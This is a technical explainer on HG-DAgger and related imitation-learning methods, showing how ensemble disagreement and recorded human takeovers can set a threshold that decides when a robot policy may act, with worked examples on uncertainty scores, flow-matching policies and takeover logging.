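# Using ensemble uncertainty and human takeovers to decide when a robot policy may act

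## The problem and the proposed solution

Imitation learning is a way of programming a robot by example. A person performs the task while the robot's computer records the sensor readings and the person's actions at each moment. A training procedure then fits a function, called the robot's policy, that maps sensor readings to actions. Engineers have used this method for driving since the late 1980s, and in 2026 it is used to train large vision-language-action policies, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot arm movements.

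A robot policy trained on demonstrations produces an action for every observation, including observations unlike any in the demonstrations, and the action itself does not show whether it should be trusted. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane et al., 2018) proposes representing the policy as an ensemble of neural networks trained for the same task and using their disagreement as a measure of "doubt". A human supervisor watches the robot and takes control whenever it gets into trouble, and the level of doubt is recorded at each takeover. The recorded level can later serve as a threshold, below which the policy acts and above which a more cautious controller does.

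### Why small errors grow

Behavior cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action from each observation. It assumes that test cases come from the same source as the training cases. This assumption fails for a robot because its own actions determine what it sees next. The result is what researchers call compounding error. For example, a slightly wrong steering command puts a car slightly off the line the demonstrator drove. The policy has fewer examples there, so its next command is likely to be worse, and the car drifts further.

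Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, show how a policy's mistakes can compound in the worst case. Suppose the policy errs with probability ε in the states that the demonstrator visits, and the task lasts T steps. The policy can make its first mistake at any of the T steps, with probability ε at each, and that mistake can lead to mistakes at all the remaining steps, of which there are up to T. The expected number of mistakes can therefore reach T²ε. With an error rate of 0.1 percent and 100 steps, the worst case is 10 mistakes per run, compared with 0.1 if no mistake led to others.

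More demonstrations do not necessarily help. Ross and colleagues trained a program to steer a kart in a racing game where the track floats in space and a bad turn sends the kart over the edge. Extra laps by the human expert left the number of falls unchanged, because the laps all looked alike and none contained a recovery. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned player kept getting stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the data contained no examples of standing right next to one.

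They proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which first runs a cloned policy. The supervisor then supplies the correct action for each state the policy reached, and the policy trains again on the old and new data together. After 15 rounds, the kart no longer fell off the track. DAgger's guarantee limits how much worse the policy performs than the supervisor to roughly u·T·ε. Here ε is now an error rate on states that the learned policies visit, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the performance gap if the supervisor handles everything afterwards. If the supervisor can recover within a few steps, u is small and the gap grows only in proportion to the length of the task, but u can be as large as T when a single wrong action can ruin the whole run, and the advantage over cloning then disappears.

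*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) later showed that quadratic growth is not inevitable. Plain cloning of a deterministic expert achieves linear growth when the policy is trained with the logarithmic loss instead, which penalizes it for giving a low probability to the demonstrated action. Without further assumptions, querying the expert interactively cannot improve on this. But the proofs need a kind of accuracy that *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows to be unattainable when actions are continuous, as steering angles and joint movements are. In that setting, the error of a smooth, deterministic imitator can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that damps disturbances on its own. Richer policies, such as ones that commit to several actions at a time, reduce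 this error growth, as do demonstrations that spread widely enough over the possible states.

Compounding error also doesn't fully explain how robot policies behave in practice. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines why manipulation policies do better when they carry out several planned actions before taking a new observation. On a furniture-assembly task, measures against compounding error, including HG-DAgger, mattered less than whether the demonstrator had relied on memory that the policy lacked. The case for a gate still holds, because it requires only that robots sometimes reach states their demonstrations do not cover and that their actions there are unreliable.

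### From a coin toss to a human hand

A gate is the rule that determines, at each step, whether the policy or something else controls the robot. DAgger and the methods derived from it differ mainly in this rule.

DAgger's own gate is random: the robot executes the supervisor's action with probability β and the policy's action otherwise. β usually shrinks from round to round. In their driving comparison, Kelly and colleagues started it at 0.85 and multiplied it by 0.85 after every round. The choice doesn't depend on the situation, so the robot still executes a plainly dangerous action from the policy with probability 1 − β.

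DAgger also suits human supervisors badly. People steer by feeling how the vehicle responds, but under DAgger the person's wheel controls the car only some of the time, or never if β is zero. Kelly and colleagues argue that people experience this as lag and begin to overcorrect. The overcorrections then enter the training data as examples of good driving. Raising β gives the person more control, but at β = 1 DAgger becomes behavior cloning.

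SafeDAgger decides who acts by testing for disagreement instead of flipping a coin. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, measured the squared distance between the policy's steering angle and the supervisor's, and withheld control from the policy when that distance exceeded a preset limit. To avoid asking the supervisor at every step, they trained a second network, the safety policy, to predict from the camera image whether the distance would exceed the limit. They suggested that the same network could automatically hand control of a car to its human driver. They tested the method in a racing simulator, with a rule-based program as the supervisor.

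A fixed limit on disagreement between policy and supervisor is a problem because the same deviation can be harmless on an open road and fatal beside a wall. In *EnsembleDAgger*, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) added a second condition, so that the policy acts only if its action is close to the supervisor's and the ensemble's uncertainty is below a limit. They call the states in which a gate lets the policy act the *permitted set*. On a simulated pendulum, they mapped this set for each condition separately, adjusting the limits so that both sets had the same size. The uncertainty limit produced a permitted set around the states in the training data, whereas the set under the disagreement limit was scattered wherever policy and supervisor happened to agree, often in dangerous regions.

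Doubt is also useful in deployment because the robot can compute it from the ensemble and the current observation alone, with nobody at the controls. A direct comparison with the supervisor's action is possible only while a supervisor is acting.

EnsembleDAgger lacked a way to choose the limits. Menda and colleagues said so, and cited HG-DAgger as providing one for real vehicles.

### How HG-DAgger works

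HG stands for "human-gated". The supervisor watches the policy drive and takes over when they see it enter an unsafe region. They have full, uninterrupted control while they steer back to safety, and then they return control to the policy. In Kelly and colleagues' test car, the supervisor took control by turning the steering wheel and gave it back by pressing a button. The parked cars in the road were simulated, and a separate safety driver sat in the vehicle throughout.

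In symbols, let P be the permitted set, here the states that the supervisor judges safe. The gate g(xₜ) equals 1 when the state xₜ at time t lies outside P, and 0 when it lies inside. The rule for who acts during the i-th round of training is then

πᵢ(xₜ) = g(xₜ) · π_H(xₜ) + (1 − g(xₜ)) · π_N(oₜ)

where π_H is the human supervisor and π_N the current policy. Outside the permitted set the first term survives and the person acts; inside it the second term survives and the policy acts. The two take different inputs on purpose. The supervisor responds to the full situation xₜ, the policy only to its observation oₜ, which in these experiments consisted of the car's position, heading and speed, the distances to the lane edges, and the distance to the nearest obstacle in each lane. Nobody writes P down in advance. It exists in the supervisor's judgment and becomes visible only through what the supervisor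 does.

Training begins with behavior cloning, on 10,000 labeled actions in the driving study. Each later round consists of several rollouts, or runs of the policy. While the supervisor has control, the algorithm stores every observation together with the supervisor's action. At the single time step at which the supervisor is taking control, it also writes the ensemble's current doubt into a separate log. When the round ends, the new observation–action pairs join the training set and the policy trains again. Kelly and colleagues ran five such rounds, with about 2,000 new labels in each except the last, which yielded fewer because the policy had by then learned to stay out of trouble. After the final round the algorithm computes a threshold τ from the later entries in the log and returns two things: the finished policy and τ. (In SafeDAgger and EnsembleDAgger the letter τ denotes the limit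 on disagreement with the supervisor, a different quantity.)

The policy learns how to recover by training on the corrections. The doubt log turns the supervisor's unwritten judgment into a number, τ. The permitted set can then be estimated as all states in which doubt is at most τ, a condition that a computer can check.

Kelly and colleagues used the estimate only to assess the finished policy. They started the policy in states on either side of the threshold and counted collisions and departures from the road, with no supervisor stepping in. They proposed automatic switching to a safer controller at deployment as future work. So the 2018 paper has a person operate the gate and provides a threshold that a machine could use, but it does not test a machine-operated gate.

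The standard terms are now human-gated control, in which the supervisor decides when to take over, and robot-gated control, in which the robot decides when to ask for help. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes the tradeoff between them. People are good at spotting mistakes and foreseeing their consequences, but under human-gated control they must watch the whole time. Robot-gated control removes the need for constant watching but depends entirely on the quality of the robot's criterion for asking. HG-DAgger gathers its evidence under human-gated control and derives from it a criterion that a robot-gated system could use.

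Practitioners have adopted the first half more readily. A survey of robot learning, *Physical AI* (2026), lists HG-DAgger under human-gated takeover, in contrast to ThriftyDAgger, in which the robot requests help in novel or risky states. *DeMaVLA* (2026) presents a vision-language-action policy that folds laundry, and it gives essentially the rule above. An operator steps in, corrects the robot and lets go, and the corrections are used for retraining. The procedure does not log doubt or learn a threshold.

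### What doubt measures, and two ways to be wrong

Treating uncertainty as a warning requires distinguishing between two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing data. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the variation in predictions across all the parameter settings that fit the training data. An ensemble samples a few of these settings, which takes a lot of computation for the largest policies. Aleatoric uncertainty is variation that more data would not remove. If some careful drivers pass a parked car with one meter to spare and others with two, a thousand more demonstrations will show the same spread. Only epistemic uncertainty suggests that the robot is in a situation it hasn't learned to handle. Ensembles are attractive here because their members disagree more where experience is limited, and this disagreement falls as data accumulate.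 *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026), a driving study, relies on this property.

Treating unfamiliar states as unsafe is an assumption, however. Kelly and colleagues defend it by arguing that the policy has had little practice in unfamiliar states, and that dangerous places tend to be rare in the data because good drivers avoid them. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks have bottlenecks where even an expert must repeatedly pass close to danger, so a state there can be both familiar and risky.

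A gate that relies on uncertainty can fail to warn in time before a failure, or it can raise a false alarm and stop a run that would have succeeded. Cai and colleagues show one example of each error in a driving simulator, using the ensemble's variance and a fixed limit. In the first, the car ahead suddenly turns right and the human supervisor intervenes, but the variance stays under the limit, and the safety violation comes without a warning. In the second, the variance crosses the limit as a better-trained policy approaches a curve that the supervisor trusts it to handle. Cai and colleagues chose these examples to motivate a rival method, so the examples show that both errors happen, but not how often.

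False alarms also occur when a scene is unusual but harmless, such as when the background has changed or an unfamiliar object sits at the edge of the table. Better uncertainty estimates would not prevent these alarms. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) addresses this by passing each statistical alarm to a vision-language model, which discards anomalies that do not threaten the task.

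### What a builder has to do

Turning the 2018 proposal into a working gate takes more than the algorithm supplies. Roughly in order, someone building one must:

1. Build the score. Train several networks for the same task and reduce their disagreement to one number per observation.
2. Record takeovers, with the doubt at each, and work out what each one means. The operators in *DeMaVLA* step in when the robot is in danger and also when it is merely doing the job badly, and a log that mixes the two will not yield a clean safety limit.
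3. Set the threshold, knowing that a lower one buys fewer misses with more false alarms.
4. Decide whether to train a separate risk predictor on the takeovers, as Cai and colleagues did, in place of a bare limit on doubt.
5. Test the score against real failures, in runs that played no part in setting the threshold.
6. Connect the alarm to a fallback (a person, a conservative controller or a safe stop) that can cope with the state in which the alarm goes off.
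7. Keep the gate valid in use. Retraining changes the networks, and a threshold learned from the old ensemble may not fit the new one.

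## Building the ensemble and computing doubt

Doubt can serve as a warning only if the networks in the ensemble agree in situations covered by their training data and disagree elsewhere. Training encourages only the agreement, while the disagreement is a by-product of how neural networks fit data.

### Why the networks agree near the data

A network starts with random weights, so even before training it computes some arbitrary function of its input. Training changes that function until it reproduces the demonstrated actions. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, give a formula for the end result in an idealized case: extremely wide networks that train to completion on squared error. For a single demonstration, with observation x₁ and action y₁, the formula reduces to

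f(x) = f₀(x) − r · (f₀(x₁) − y₁)

where f₀ is the random starting function and f the trained one. The bracket is the error that the untrained network makes on the demonstration. The factor r measures how strongly a training step at x₁ also moves the output at x, relative to its effect at x₁ itself. At the demonstration r equals 1, the starting function cancels, and every network outputs y₁. For an observation so different that r is close to 0, the correction vanishes and each network keeps its arbitrary starting value. Networks with different starting weights therefore give the same answer at the data and unrelated answers far away from it.

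Two networks with identical starting weights and identical training would agree on every observation, however strange. Far from the training data, the amount of disagreement depends on the scale of the random starting weights, which the engineer chooses. A doubt of 0.01 therefore has meaning only in comparison with other values from the same ensemble, and is not a probability.

### What the Gaussian process comparison supports

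Kelly and colleagues expect doubt to be high in poorly sampled regions because they assume an ensemble approximates a Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions that, given some data, yields a prediction and a variance for every input. The variance is small near the data and rises toward a maximum farther away. A gate needs a measure like this, but the exact computation grows with the cube of the number of training examples. An ensemble would approximate it with less computation.

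The source they cite for the assumption does not establish it. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, present ensembles as a non-Bayesian alternative and support them with experiments. Later theory shows that the equivalence fails even for infinitely wide networks, and the case of a single demonstration is enough to see why. Suppose the starting functions have variance v at every input, and correlation c between x and x₁. Across the trained networks, the variance at x is then

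v · (1 − c²) + v · (r − c)²

A Gaussian process with the same starting assumptions would have only the first term. The two agree if r equals c, but in a standard network these quantities come from different formulas. He and colleagues remove the mismatch by adding a fixed random function to each member, which takes negligible extra computation. They prove that the corrected ensemble makes more conservative predictions than the standard one. More broadly, *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) notes that small classical ensembles offer well-founded measures of uncertainty, but recent experiments suggest that the intuitions behind them do not apply to networks with more parameters than training examples.

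Menda and colleagues compared four methods on a toy problem, fitting a wavy curve from eight noise-free points. They used a Gaussian process, an ensemble of ten networks, an ensemble of ten networks that also predicted their own variance, and a single network with dropout (described below). Both ensembles looked most like the Gaussian process, but the comparison was by eye, after every method's uncertainty had been rescaled to the same total. It therefore supports the shape of the ensemble's uncertainty, which is low at the data and higher between and beyond them, but does not test its size. This limitation is acceptable for HG-DAgger because its threshold comes from recorded takeovers and does not require interpreting doubt as a probability.

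### The formula, worked through

HG-DAgger's policy outputs a steering angle and a speed. For an observation oₜ, let Cₜ be the covariance matrix of the members' outputs. Its diagonal holds the variance of each output across the members. Doubt is the Euclidean norm of that diagonal:

d(oₜ) = ‖diag(Cₜ)‖₂

In other words, one takes the variance of each action dimension, squares these variances, adds them and takes the square root. Kelly and colleagues do not state how many members they used. Suppose there are five, with steering in radians and speed as a fraction of a top speed of 10 meters per second:

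| Member | Steering | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Mean | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Variance | 0.0002 | 0.0008 |

For steering, the deviations from the mean are 0, 0.02, −0.02, 0.01 and −0.01. Their squares add up to 0.001, and dividing by five gives 0.0002. The same steps give 0.0008 for speed. Doubt is then √(0.0002² + 0.0008²), or about 0.00082. (Some software divides by four instead of five, which raises every doubt value by a quarter. This is harmless as long as the threshold comes from the same software.)

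Doubt depends heavily on the units. If the same policy expressed speed in meters per second, the speed variance would be 100 times larger, 0.08, and doubt would also be 0.08, with almost no contribution from steering. If the members' steering proposals were ten times further apart, with some steering left and others sharply right, doubt would rise 24-fold, to 0.020, in the original units but only 3 percent with speed in meters per second. A gate using meters per second would therefore barely respond to the disagreement about which way to turn. Expressing steering in degrees would cause the opposite problem, since its variance would be 0.66 and speed would contribute almost nothing to doubt.

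One remedy is to divide each action dimension by its standard deviation in the demonstrations, so that disagreement is measured relative to that dimension's normal variation. Kelly and colleagues report no such scaling. Even with scaling, the formula gives every dimension equal weight, although a steering error may be far more dangerous than a speed error of the same relative size. The formula also ignores the off-diagonal entries of Cₜ. In the table, members that steer more always drive faster, but doubt would be the same if steering and speed were unrelated.

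Even good normalization of the actions doesn't make it predictable how far the ensemble members will differ either, so a limit set by hand tends to be wrong, as *CubeDAgger* (Kobayashi, 2026) notes. CubeDAgger keeps a separate limit for each action dimension and trains the ensemble to fit it. An extra term in the training objective pushes the member furthest from the supervisor's action to stay within the limit, while preventing all members from matching that action perfectly. HG-DAgger works in the opposite order, training the ensemble first and then setting the threshold from takeovers. However, CubeDAgger's extra term acts only on recorded states, so it doesn't control the spread in unfamiliar states, which the gate most depends on.

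### From "unfamiliar" to "risky"

Doubt at best measures unfamiliarity. The step from there to danger rests on a chain of assumptions that Menda and colleagues set out for EnsembleDAgger:

1. The supervisor avoids failures and rarely goes near them, so states unlike the demonstrations are probably closer to failure.
2. Doubt rises with unfamiliarity. It can therefore stand in for closeness to failure, and nobody needs a model of how the robot moves.
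3. To keep failures unlikely, the robot's action must stay within some distance of the supervisor's.
4. This distance should be smaller when failure is near.
5. The permitted distance should therefore shrink as doubt grows.

EnsembleDAgger simplifies the last step by keeping both of its limits fixed, because a sliding limit would add parameters to tune. A deployment gate can use only doubt, so it needs just the first two assumptions. The first assumption concerns the task and the person demonstrating it, so improving the ensemble cannot make it true.

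Menda and colleagues tested the chain in two simulations, with a computer program as the supervisor in both. The first was the pendulum described earlier, whose state is an angle and a speed of rotation and whose action is a torque. The policy was an ensemble of ten small networks. As training went on, they enlarged the permitted sets of both rules, keeping the two equal in volume. Under the doubt rule, the policy carried the pendulum to the edge of the familiar region, where the supervisor took over and produced new examples. Under the rule based on disagreement with the supervisor, the policy rarely left the supervisor's usual paths, so the new data added little. The policy trained under the doubt rule could balance the pendulum from a much larger set of starting states.

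Equal volumes make the comparison fair but are impractical in larger problems, so the pendulum experiments were also run with limits fixed in advance, each repeated 30 times over six rounds. The doubt rule produced no failures. The other rule produced failures at both settings, with fewer failures but slower learning at the stricter one. Both settings also gave the policy a permitted set many times larger than the doubt rule did, so part of the difference in safety may reflect how strict the rules were rather than what they measured.

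The second simulation was HalfCheetah, a standard test in which a two-legged figure learns to run. It has 18 observed quantities and 6 action dimensions. The policy was an ensemble of five networks, and Menda and colleagues tested five limits for each rule, repeating each test 100 times. For the same loss in the combined score of policy and supervisor, the doubt rule produced a better policy. Combining the two rules always made the joint system more cautious, but it improved the trained policy at only one setting, and only slightly. HalfCheetah does not define failure, so Menda and colleagues used a drop in the running score as a proxy for danger.

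These experiments support the second assumption, that doubt rises with unfamiliarity, for policies whose inputs are a few physical quantities. Camera images are a harder case, because two images can differ in thousands of pixels and still require the same action.

### How to build the ensemble

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five ensemble members by default. Menda and colleagues used ten on the pendulum but five on HalfCheetah to save computing time, which grows in proportion to the number of members. Small ensembles give noisy variance estimates. If the members' outputs follow a normal distribution, the typical error in a variance estimated from M members is √(2/(M − 1)) times the true variance, or 47 percent for ten members, 71 percent for five and 141 percent for two.

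Members can differ in their starting weights, their training data or both. Bootstrapping, a traditional method, gives each member a random sample drawn with replacement from the demonstrations, so each sample contains only about 63 percent of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made their networks worse, and that random starting weights and a different order of the data were enough. For a robot policy, withholding a third of the demonstrations could also remove the few recoveries that matter most. However, ensemble members often converge to similar functions, and doubt then stays low where it should rise.

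Each network can output an action alone or an action with a predicted variance. If the networks predict variances, the ensemble's total variance is the average of those variances plus the variance of the predicted actions across networks. The first term captures aleatoric spread, which the networks learn from the demonstrations, and the second measures their disagreement. If every network in the worked example also predicted a steering variance of 0.001, the total would be 0.0012, of which only 0.0002 is disagreement. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that networks trained to predict their variance described overall uncertainty better than the spread of plain outputs did. But a gate that used the total variance would also block the policy wherever careful drivers merely differ in style. Plain outputs are adequate for gating, and they are easier to train. In the toy comparison, the plain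 ensemble needed 300 passes through the data and the variance-predicting one needed 2,400.

Of the substitutes for an ensemble, dropout takes the least computation. It randomly switches off some of a network's units, usually only during training. An engineer can leave it on afterward, query a single network many times and measure the spread of the answers. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues report that ensembles matched or outperformed this method on their tests. They also object that engineers often fix the dropout rate without reference to the data, whereas any sensible measure of what a network has learned has to depend on the data.

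### When several actions are correct

All of this assumes that each observation has one right action, apart from noise. Menda and colleagues state this assumption, which fails when, for example, a car can pass an obstacle on either side.

Suppose half the demonstrations steer left around an obstacle, at −0.3, and half steer right, at +0.3. A network that minimizes squared error will learn the average, which is 0. With enough data, all five members learn this average, so doubt is close to zero even as the car drives straight at the obstacle.

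Now suppose each network consistently steers to one side of the obstacle, three to the left and two to the right. Every network outputs a safe action, but the steering variance is 0.086, about 100 times the doubt in the worked example, so the gate closes. If the gate stayed open, the robot would execute the average of the five actions, −0.06, and hit the obstacle. Variance can therefore be lowest when the policy is wrong and high when every network is right. More networks or more data won't fix this, because the problem comes from summarizing two good options with a mean and a variance.

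### Disagreement between flow-matching policies

Current robot policies avoid the averaging problem by representing a distribution of actions. Many vision-language-action policies do this with flow matching, which transforms random noise step by step into a chunk, a short sequence of upcoming actions. At each step the network outputs a velocity, which specifies how to change the current numbers. Different noise leads to different chunks, so the same policy can pass left on one run and right on another.

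Variety in one policy's outputs then doesn't indicate ignorance, and neither does a difference between samples from two policies. Two identical policies might each choose −0.3 or +0.3 with equal probability. Independent samples from them would differ by 0.6 half the time, although the policies agree completely. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) compares the velocities instead.

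The method starts from a standard definition of epistemic uncertainty, which is the uncertainty of the ensemble's combined distribution minus the average uncertainty of its members. The subtraction removes the variety that all members share, such as the choice between left and right. The result equals the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between each member and the combined distribution, where KL divergence measures how different two probability distributions are. The average KL divergence between pairs of members is never smaller, so it can serve as an upper bound.

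Computing that divergence directly would require the probability of each generated chunk, which is too expensive for outputs with hundreds of numbers. Römer and colleagues prove that for two flow-matching policies it equals

KL(p¹‖p²) = ∫₀¹ s/(1 − s) · E‖u¹ₛ(x) − u²ₛ(x)‖² ds

Here s is the flow time, which runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (finished actions), u¹ and u² are the two velocities, and E is the average over points x along the first policy's path. The proof tracks the divergence as s increases:

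1. At s = 0 both policies have the same noise, so the divergence is zero.
2. It then grows at a rate given by the average product of two differences: the difference in velocities, and the difference in the gradients of the log-probabilities.
3. For the straight paths from noise to action that these policies use, the gradient at x is (s·uₛ(x) − x)/(1 − s). When one policy's gradient is subtracted from the other's, the −x terms cancel, leaving s/(1 − s) times the velocity difference.
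4. The product is therefore s/(1 − s) times the squared velocity difference. Adding it up over all s gives the formula.

Römer and colleagues call the score velocity-field disagreement. To compute it, the program runs one policy through its usual ten steps and queries the other at the same intermediate points. It then squares the differences, weights them, and averages them. The weight rises from 0.11 at s = 0.1 to 1 at s = 0.5 and 9 at s = 0.9, so disagreement about the nearly finished action counts most. The weight would be infinite at s = 1, but the last evaluation comes one step earlier. The score therefore depends on the step size, so a threshold is valid only for the settings under which it was measured.

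If both policies have learned the same two options, their velocities match and the score is zero. Römer and colleagues tested this on a toy problem with two correct answers for every input, training five models on 4,000 inputs from a ring-shaped region. The score was low on the ring, despite the two answers, and high away from it, much like the models' true error. However, the formula is exact only for ideal velocities, and a few trained networks are a small sample of the networks that would fit the data. Velocity-field disagreement is a better-justified measure than variance for these policies, but it also needs an empirical threshold.

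Training several such policies from scratch would take too much compute, so Römer and colleagues fine-tune one pretrained policy twice on the same data in different random orders. Because the two members share a starting point, the explanation based on different random starting functions no longer applies in its simple form. The members have to grow apart during fine-tuning, and apparently they do so enough, since larger ensembles were hardly better at ranking tasks by difficulty. It may help that the score combines the differences over a whole chunk, which in their main simulation has 50 steps of 7 numbers each, while HG-DAgger computes doubt from two variances.

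On a running robot, the acting policy already computes its own velocities, so the only added computation is for the other member's velocities. Römer and colleagues measured the added time for SmolVLA, a policy with 550 million parameters that takes 170 milliseconds to generate a chunk on a high-end graphics card. They tried fewer flow times, fewer chunks per decision, and a noisy copy of the policy in place of a second trained member. Balanced accuracy in the table, measured on a real robot arm, is the average of the share of failed runs with an alarm and the share of successful runs without one. Guessing would score 0.5.

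| Networks compared | Flow times | Chunks | Balanced accuracy | Added time | Total time relative to the policy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four members | 4 | 8 | 0.78 | 251 ms | 2.48× |
| Two members | 4 | 8 | 0.73 | 89 ms | 1.53× |
| Two members | 1 | 8 | 0.72 | 49 ms | 1.29× |
| Two members | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 32 ms | 1.19× |
| Policy and noisy copy | 1 | 1 | 0.68 | 29 ms | 1.17× |

The added time can be cut from 89 to 32 milliseconds, which lowers accuracy by three points. Adding two more members raises accuracy by five points but almost triples the added time. Even the slowest version may be fast enough for a robot that computes a new chunk only every second or so.

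Using a noisy copy avoids training a second member but saves hardly any running time. Römer and colleagues make the copy by adding random noise to the policy's weights, in proportion to the weights' normal spread, and then keep it fixed. Accuracy was steady over a moderate range of noise but fell below 0.46 when they added too much to the vision-language part. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) also approximates an ensemble by varying a single pretrained policy without retraining it. A more formal method, the Laplace approximation, uses the training data to estimate which weight changes are plausible. Römer and colleagues applied it only to SmolVLA's last layer. It took about five hours per version of the policy, compared with 30 minutes for fine-tuning a second member, and its scores matched the policy's success rates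 less well.

### A score from a single policy

Disagreement is an indirect way to find out whether the demonstrations cover a situation. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, measure coverage directly. A trained policy converts every observation into an embedding, a long list of internal numbers. Keller and colleagues store the embeddings of observations from the training demonstrations and compare each new embedding z with this stored set Z. Their score is the variance of a Gaussian process:

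u(z) = k(z, z) − k(z, Z) (K + λI)⁻¹ k(Z, z)

The function k measures the similarity of two embeddings, which is 1 when they are identical and falls toward 0 with distance, at a rate set by a length ℓ. K contains the similarities among the stored embeddings, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. With a single stored embedding at distance d, the score is 1 − k²/(1 + λ), where k = exp(−d²/2ℓ²). For λ = 0.001, the score is 0.001 at the stored embedding, 0.63 at distance ℓ, and more than 0.999 at 3ℓ.

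Apart from λ, this is the 1 − c² from the earlier comparison, the part of the variance that an ensemble shares with a Gaussian process. This method uses an actual Gaussian process, but its approximation is to assume that distance between embeddings reflects differences that matter for the task. Because the formula contains no actions, the score can't rise because there are two correct ways around an obstacle or because the policy has failed to learn the demonstrated action. If the policy maps a new scene to almost the same embedding as a familiar one, the score won't reflect the difference.

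Keller and colleagues call the component that computes the score a head, and they test two versions on SmolVLA. One reads the output of the vision-language part, which the policy needs anyway to act. The other reads the part that generates actions, near the end of its ten steps, and has to run most of that part again. Neither changes the policy or requires further training. In simulation, both ranked tasks by difficulty about as well as velocity-field disagreement did.

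They timed the methods while repeatedly collecting demonstrations and retraining:

| | Vision-language head | Action head | Velocity-field disagreement, two members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra computing per retraining round | 1.0 min | 12.0 min | 43.8 min |
| Scoring 500 starting situations | 0.8 min | 8.9 min | 38.8 min |

Most of the 43.8 minutes goes into fine-tuning the second policy, which also needs about four hours of initial training. Over 15 rounds, the vision-language head took about 15 minutes of computing and the two-member ensemble about 15 hours. The savings in training should grow with the size of the policy. The nearly fifty-fold reduction in scoring time matters less for a running robot, because Keller and colleagues timed the full version of velocity-field disagreement, and the reduced version adds only 32 milliseconds per decision. The reduced version still requires a second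 trained policy.

The head has its own computing and memory demands. To score a robot in the middle of a task, the stored set must include observations from throughout the demonstrations, not just their first frames. Keller and colleagues kept every tenth frame, about 10,000 embeddings in total. Computing time grows with the cube of that number and memory with its square, so much larger sets would need approximations that they have not tested. Each retraining also changes the embeddings, so the program must recompute the whole set.

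Because a head takes so little compute, a builder can attach several to the same policy, one for each camera, one for the instruction and one for the robot's joint readings. When Keller and colleagues blacked out the wrist camera's image, the head for that camera perfectly distinguished altered observations from normal ones, while the heads that read the other inputs before the policy mixes them did not react. A supervisor who receives such an alarm knows to check the wrist camera first, whereas doubt computed from the members' actions does not show which input to check.

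## Recording human takeovers and judging what they mean

Doubt has no natural scale, so HG-DAgger relies on human takeovers to show which doubt values go with trouble. How useful this evidence is depends on what the robot's computer records around each takeover and why the person took over.

### Taking and returning control

The supervisor in Kelly and colleagues' test car had a steering wheel and pedals separate from the safety driver's. The supervisor took control by turning the wheel and returned it by pressing a button. Turning the wheel also starts the correction, so the supervisor loses no time looking for a switch, but this design makes accidental takeovers possible. For *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance systems and found that drivers sometimes switched the system off by accident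 because they put the wrong amount of force on the wheel.

Robot arms need other controls. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had participants steer a simulated arm with a SpaceMouse, a knob that responds to pushes in every direction. Participants could move the gripper along three axes and open or close it, but not rotate it, because full control would have made timely corrections harder. For a real two-armed robot, the researchers used a pair of leader arms that copied the robot's movements while the policy was acting, so a supervisor who grabbed them could continue from the robot's current pose.

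Kelly and colleagues note that HG-DAgger doesn't suit settings in which a person cannot quickly recognize an unsafe situation and react to it. Good controls help the person react faster but don't help them notice the problem sooner.

### What to log

HG-DAgger records doubt only at the step when the supervisor takes over, which is too little to judge whether doubt was unusually high at that step. Suppose doubt averages 0.012 over 50 takeovers. A policy that acts ten times a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour. If 2 percent of its ordinary steps also exceed 0.012, a gate set at that level would close on 720 steps an hour while nothing was wrong. If 40 percent exceed it, the gate would be useless. Nobody can tell which case applies from a log that contains only takeovers, so the computer should store doubt, a single number, at every step that the policy controls.

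The steps before a takeover need a fuller record because the supervisor usually reacts to something that happened earlier. The log should keep complete observations, including camera images, for longer than the slowest plausible reaction before the takeover. A few seconds may be enough for a car, but a slow robot may need half a minute because supervisors sometimes wait to see whether it will get unstuck.

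A program also needs the stored observations to recompute doubt values after retraining, since the final ensemble gives different values from the one running at the takeover. The recomputed values are biased, however, because the training data by then includes the supervisor's corrections. Doubt near those takeovers will be lower than in an equally dangerous situation that the networks have never seen. It makes sense to keep both the original and the recomputed values.

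Some recent systems already save most of this. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a version of HG-DAgger that runs on several robots at once. It stores each successful run in full and marks on every frame whether the policy or a person chose the action. A filter on the training data reduces the influence of actions around the switch of control, when operators hesitate or move abruptly. A doubt log must also include unsuccessful runs, because a failure without a takeover is the clearest evidence that the supervisor missed something.

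| What to record | When | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt and each network's proposed action | Every step, including those under human control | Shows how high doubt gets in ordinary operation |
| Who is in control | Every step | Separates the policy's states from the supervisor's |
| Full observations | From well before each takeover until the policy is back in control | Allows review and recomputation |
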